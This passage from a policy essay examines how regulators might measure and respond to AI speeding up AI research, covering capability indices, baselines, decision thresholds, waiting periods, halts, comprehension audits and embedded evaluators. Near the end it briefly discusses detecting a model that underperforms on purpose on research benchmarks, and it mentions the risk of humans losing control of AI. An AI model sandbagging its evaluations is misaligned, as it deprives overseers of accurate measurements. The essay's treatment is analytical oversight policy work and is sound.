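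Only the two scores that define the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, stay fixed through all of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep both values as new benchmarks are added. That keeps the numbers familiar but can hide where a revision came from. The model that scores 167 is 85% as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new data showed that the gap between the older two was 10% wider, the newest model's score would fall to about 165.5. Recent progress would look slower, although only the estimate of earlier progress had changed.

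### The vanishing baseline

Anthropic compares current progress partly with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. That baseline gets older every year, and a company founded today might never have one. Anthropic reports that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of its research, and nobody can observe how fast such a company would now progress without AI.

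The rate of progress before AI helped is a doubtful estimate of what the rate would be without AI today. Suppose an index rose by 15 points a year before AI helped and now rises by 24. The 9-point difference may not be AI's contribution. Without AI, progress might have slowed because further discoveries became harder, or sped up because the company had far more chips.

| Assumed rate today without AI | Current rate compared with it |
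| --- | --- |
| 10 points a year | 2.4 times |
| 15 points a year (no change) | 1.6 times |
| 20 points a year | 1.2 times |

Whether AI has doubled the rate depends entirely on the assumption in the first column. Growth in compute alone could change the rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year. If training computation grew 4-fold instead of 3-fold in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 12-fold instead of 9-fold, and progress would be 13% faster with no extra help from AI.

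A more recent baseline would reflect current conditions better, but AI might already have sped up progress during the baseline period. If it did so by 10%, progress measured at 1.82 times the baseline rate would be twice as fast as progress without AI (1.82 × 1.1 ≈ 2).

Experiments could narrow the range a little. A company could ask some researchers to work without AI, though METR's developers increasingly refused to. Even willing researchers would still be using code, data and ideas that AI had helped produce.

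A regulator could avoid the problem by writing a number into the rule, such as 28 ECI points a year. Everyone would then know what rate the rule required, but the threshold would no longer measure AI's contribution, so the regulator would need separate evidence of what caused the progress. The number would also still depend on which past rate the regulator used as a baseline. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't use extended reasoning. Doubling the 14-point rate gives 28, which the industry has not reached, but doubling the 6-point rate gives 12, which it has already passed.

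### What price statistics offer

Statisticians who measure inflation have long dealt with ageing measures. They track the price of a basket of goods, but people's purchases change and old products disappear. If they compared a new basket's price directly with the old one's, they would mix up changes in price with changes in contents. They therefore price both baskets for the same period and join the two series there, which is called chaining.

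An AI evaluator can do the same with two sets of tasks. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours on the old set and 6 on the new one, and a later model reaches 24 hours on the new set. Chaining compares the two results from the new set, 6 and 24, so the horizon quadrupled and the later model would have a horizon of 32 hours on the old scale. Comparing 24 with 8 would mix the two sets and make it look as if the horizon had only tripled. The evaluator should test several models on both sets, because a single model might happen to suit one of them. This has to happen before the old set is saturated, or the strongest models will have no reliable score on it. Small errors can build up over many links, so chained results from distant years deserve less trust than recent ones.

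Choosing a new baseline for the speed of AI research changes the threshold itself. Moving from the 6-point baseline to the 14-point one would allow companies to progress more than twice as fast before the duty began. By contrast, when a statistical office rebases a price index so that prices in 2025 equal 100 instead of prices in 1983, every index value changes but the inflation rate does not.

Governments have also had to decide what happens when price data change after publication. US tax law uses a chained price index that statisticians revise for about a year, but the law specifies which published values to use, so later revisions don't alter anyone's tax bracket. For its inflation-linked bonds, the Treasury uses the first published figure even if statisticians later revise it.

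Figures can also be missing. A government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from releasing a consumer price report for October 2025. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) reports that most monthly inflation rates for October and November were unavailable, so the bank had to construct monthly rates for its forecasts. For its bonds, the Treasury used an existing formula that continued the trend of the previous twelve months. That formula would be a poor solution for AI because it would assume that progress had not sped up.

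A measure fixed in law can stay in use long after it is found to be flawed. Britain's Retail Prices Index lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013 because of a flawed formula, but the government's statisticians kept publishing it, partly because payments on government bonds depended on it. They don't plan to bring its methods into line with a better index until 2030.

A rule based on the speed of AI research therefore has to settle several things before the first result arrives:

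- **Version.** The rule should name the tasks, the test software and the statistical method. A new version should apply only after the evaluator has tested several models on both.
- **Baseline.** The rule should give the period and the resulting rate, and say whether either can change. If the evaluator switches versions, it should recalculate the baseline with the new method, so that a change of method doesn't look like a change of speed.
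- **Revisions.** The first published result should decide whether the duty begins. An honest correction should change what a company must do from then on, without making its past conduct unlawful. A company that supplied false data should not get this protection.
- **Missing results.** The rule should say what happens if a company submits nothing, or if a model exceeds the limit of the test. A result of "at least 16 hours" could be enough for a report even if nobody can calculate a rate from it.
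- **Replacement.** Someone needs the power to approve a new measure quickly. A law that named METR's January 2026 tasks would have needed a replacement by May.

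## What should crossing a threshold trigger?

Even if a rule specifies its tests, its baseline and how it handles corrections, it can still impose the wrong duty when the threshold is crossed. The right duty depends on how likely it is that research has really sped up and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the chance that the rate has really doubled is *p*, imposing the duty wastes (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and doing nothing loses *pM*. The regulator should therefore act when

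*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose a miss costs 20 units.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of a real doubling above which the duty is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 1 | 5% |
| Audit | 5 | 20% |
| Licence | 20 | 50% |

In the earlier example of an index read every quarter, a six-month trend caught half of all real doublings and gave a false alarm in about 4% of checks. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance of a doubling, an alarm would raise that chance to about 40%:

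(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.40

That supports a report or an audit but not a licence. If the regulator had started with an estimate of 10%, an alarm would raise the chance to 58%, enough for a licence, and without an alarm it would still be 5.5%. A report would then be worthwhile with or without an alarm, so companies might as well file one every quarter, and the regulator could reserve the trigger for heavier duties.

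In October, METR estimated a factor of roughly 2 for Anthropic, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If that means about even odds that the true factor is at least 2, an audit is easily worthwhile and a licence is a close call.

All of this depends on *M*, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks a missed speed-up could lead to humans losing control of AI might put *M* at 2,000, which would justify even a licence at odds of 1%, while someone who expects progress to level off might put it at 2. Better measurement of the rate won't resolve their disagreement.

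*M* also differs between duties, because a report prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. If an agency would act on only one report in ten, *M* falls from 20 units to 2, and requiring a report makes sense only above 33%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a proposal for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, dangerous models would be released by default, but making companies wait for its tests would delay harmless models.

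### Why even a report can cost too much

An *F* of 1 depends on the assumption that a report stays short. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a discouraging example from American environmental law. Federal agencies have to write an impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. A 2014 government report estimated that the average statement took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years, and cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

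California and New York try to spare smaller AI companies by applying provisions of their laws only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though according to Lawfare, startups dispute that this relieves them of the burden. A rule about the speed of frontier research would cover only a few very rich companies, which probably worry more about secrecy than paperwork. A useful report would explain how much faster research is going and why. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would also want that information, and giving the agency a copy would create another place to steal it from.

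IFP proposes a compromise: it wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections, but it asks companies to publish information about automation trends voluntarily. This fits IFP's preference for policies that cost little and are unlikely to be misused, but a trigger can't depend on a figure that a company is free to withhold.

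Competition with China is a stronger objection to heavy duties than to light ones. A quarterly report would hardly slow American companies down, but a halt might. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that President Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for milder rules. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would still need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, a 90-day halt would use up about a quarter of that year.

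Officials could also abuse the power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who objects that plans to restrain AI do nothing to restrain the officials who control the kill switch. He also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and shut everyone else out. Le Pogam has a commercial interest here, but AI Futures, which wants much stricter rules than he does, shares part of the worry. It points out that when a decision rests on an assessor's judgement, a government can punish a company it dislikes and nobody can prove the bias. This risk is much greater with a licence than with a standard form.

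One way to reduce *F* is to delay a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work. The Institute for Law and AI paper calls this an automatability trigger. In its sample wording, a law on models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a suitable automated test. The test would have to identify which models the law covers, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, and cost no more than $10,000 per model.

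If automation cut the cost of a report from 1 to 0.1, requiring one would make sense when the chance of danger is 0.5% instead of 5%. But if one model in 200 were really dangerous, even a test that accurate would raise about two false alarms for every real one. The paper also concedes that the danger might arrive before the tool does. That seems a serious flaw for a rule about the speed of research, because the rule would start too late if AI got better at research sooner than at compliance.

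### Slowing research down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. IFP suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of research most likely to cause severe harm. When a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications, or making AI and society safer.

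A false alarm would waste little under this plan, since the chips would still do useful work and capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today. The hard part is choosing the thresholds. IFP calls for careful analysis and wants CAISI to write guidelines on rapid improvement, but a regulator would still have much to decide before it had an enforceable rule.

AI Futures puts numbers on a similar idea. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The government would measure capabilities with something like the ECI and adjust the percentages. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so that any company passing off capabilities research as safety work would give its discoveries to competitors. AI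 Futures still assumes in its modelling that the safety work would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, for an effective total of 10%.

Because the index only adjusts the percentages, a small error in it need not switch a whole duty on or off. The quotas also apply to every company equally. AI Futures thinks their main weakness is that a constant quota gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when a delay does less good than it would later.

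#### Waiting periods

A waiting period needs no index. Another AI Futures proposal would let companies use a model for research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a speed limit of this kind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) says he has 60 to 90 days in mind, and Freedom Bunker reports that an agency could extend the period. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and exempts safety work.

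The table shows how many ECI points the models doing the research would trail behind the newest one.

| Waiting period | Ordinary progress (15 points a year) | Doubled (30) | Fivefold (75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 7.4 | 18 |
| 9 months | 11 | 23 | 56 |

The wait holds companies back more as progress speeds up, even though nobody has to calculate the rate or work out what caused it. It also limits how often one model can help build the next. A 90-day wait allows this at most four times a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait allows it at most 26 times. As AI Futures points out, people who doubt that AI will speed up research much may accept such a rule because they expect it to make little difference.

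The drawback is that the wait burdens companies all the time, even when progress is normal. Auditors would also have to read logs of what a model did and decide which uses counted as research. Frequent model updates create another problem. If every update restarted the clock, a company that fixed a bug in its research assistant would lose the use of it for three months. But a company could gradually turn an old model into a new one without waiting if small updates didn't count.

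#### Stopping altogether

The critic of OpenAI's fivefold threshold set the halt at a two-month time horizon because that is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The critic admits the number is somewhat arbitrary but cares more about fixing a line in advance. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach two months in about a year and a half if it doubled every four months, or in nine months if the rate of progress doubled.

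A halt is the most burdensome of these duties, so it needs the most reliable measurement, which METR's tasks can't yet provide at that length.

Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. A ban would make the rate of progress irrelevant, though someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

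### Checking safeguards and understanding

Slowing research helps only if safeguards catch up in the meantime, so a more direct rule would check whether they have. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for coordinated limits on unchecked progress, and a later paper on audits describes his proposal as including capability checkpoints. His November essay contains a more direct rule of this kind, which InfoCom reports would let the authorities block the training or use of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

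A checkpoint directly addresses the worry about lost time. A company could carry on if its safeguards improved as fast as its models, but even a slow company would have to stop if its safeguards were poor. The regulator would have to measure two things instead of one, though, and there is no common scale for safeguards. Even if capabilities and safeguards each had a score with an error of 3 points, the gap between them would have an error of about 4.2 points.

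Ideally, AI Futures would directly cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, at perhaps 1% a month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate this risk. A company could then choose the least burdensome way to stay under the limit, such as switching to a less efficient but safer design, instead of slowing down across the board.

The cap is less strict than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30% after one year (1 − 0.99³⁶). AI Futures calls the 1% figure enormously high and offers it only as an example of what the United States might manage alone while staying ahead of China. A bigger problem for a regulator is that nobody could tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. Banks' default estimates were wrong too, but researchers could check them by counting the defaults.

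#### Can anyone explain the work?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether people at the company still understand what it is building, which no rate of progress measures. An outside auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes. Those questioned may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.

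Between them, they need to thoroughly understand the design, the code and how they arrived at it. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If they fail, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything.

Auditors can't check everything, so they take a sample. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is

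1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, they will still find one 58% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence about the company as a whole. Bodkin and colleagues would respond to a single failure with closer scrutiny. If the heaviest penalties required at least three failures out of 17, the first company would face them 84% of the time and the second 5% of the time.

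There is some evidence that the problem is real. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well. But the audits are untested at frontier companies and need auditors who know as much as the company's own specialists. A team could also pass an audit while doing dangerous work that it fully understands.

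Of these proposals, this one best fits the case where a company loses oversight while its rate of progress stays flat. It would also slow a company down if its research moved too fast for its staff to follow.

### Precise rules and the risks they miss

The waiting period is easy to state but only loosely connected to danger, while the risk cap concerns only danger but is nearly impossible to measure. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked about "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A forecaster at a nonprofit described this trade-off, saying "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion in AI capabilities that people fear.

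The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Several objections were about timing. One researcher at a leading company thought AI research might become automated without much consequence, in which case an early limit would have done harm without any benefit. Another researcher predicted that checking compliance would be a "nightmare".

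The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds. Still, the forecaster's point fits benchmarks and compute thresholds, which are precise but gradually stop measuring what lawmakers intended.

Vague rules have their own problems. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. A company told to report "dramatic" acceleration can decide that its own isn't dramatic. A former researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that a red line is "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see what it requires.

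The two kinds of rule suit different stages. A precise number can start an inquiry, and if the number no longer tracks the danger, the result is an unnecessary audit. People who have seen the audit should decide whether to stop a training run. They may judge badly or unfairly, so they should have to give reasons that a court can review.

### Making the trigger harder to fool

A regulator who combines several measures can choose between catching more speed-ups and raising fewer false alarms. Suppose there are three measures with independent errors, each as accurate as the six-month trend, and the prior probability of a doubling is again 5%.

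| Rule | Real doublings caught | False alarms per check | Chance of a real doubling after an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One measure | 50% | 4% | 40% |
| Any of three | 88% | 12% | 29% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 0.5% | 85% |

With the costs used earlier, any one of the three could trigger an audit, while requiring a licence would take two. In practice the gain would be smaller because the errors are not independent. The ECI and the time horizon, for instance, could both rise because models had improved at software tasks. It would help to combine different kinds of measures, such as a benchmark index, the division of computing power and an audit of what staff understand.

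AI Futures recommends including some private benchmarks, since a company can't train its models on questions it has never seen. But private benchmarks can also be faulty, so a second group of experts should check them. AI Futures suggests catching a model that underperforms on purpose by giving it extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. Auditors could also search the company's records for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

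Even good measures can miss a speed-up, so the rule needs a crude backstop, like the output floor for banks' own models. For example, every company that spends more than a fixed sum on AI research could face a yearly audit, whatever rate of progress it reports. The Institute for Law and AI paper mentions proposals to decide which companies a law covers by their total spending on research or computing power. A company can relabel some of that spending, but hiding billions of dollars would be harder than choosing a convenient baseline.

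Duties should also increase in steps. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) asked the US government to prepare separate thresholds for reporting, outside oversight and stronger security, with the first two based on the scale of training or deployment and the third on capability. Small steps give companies less reason to misreport their figures at any one threshold, because each step adds only a light duty. They also let the regulator inspect the company before the expensive duties begin.

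Finally, the rule should expire after perhaps two years unless lawmakers renew it. Before they do, someone should have to show whether alarms came before real problems, much as a drug company has to run a confirmatory trial. An end date also limits the damage if officials misuse the rule.

### What outside checks have delivered so far

State laws have contributed little to measuring research speed, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report it. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported both, along with a transparency bill in Illinois. But by June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, covering automated research among other risks, and for a government agency with the power to block a model.

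The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

Companies have made more progress with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects them to check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to the idea in September, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that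 Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei.

Even with close access, METR's October assessment of Anthropic left a wide range of possible values for the speed-up, and outsiders could not check most of the best evidence.

Access alone doesn't give an evaluator power over the company. When Amodei announced the plan, Representative Ted Lieu called it a good step but said it would have limited effect if Anthropic couldn't control its models, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Lieu asked Amodei to certify that the company could turn its models off.

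Banking is also a mixed precedent, because the risk models that German supervisors approved predicted defaults poorly. An AI evaluator is in a weaker position than a bank supervisor as long as the company can revoke its access. To support a trigger, a law would have to give evaluators the right to enter the company, test its newest internal models and publish their own estimate of the rate of progress, even if the company disagreed.
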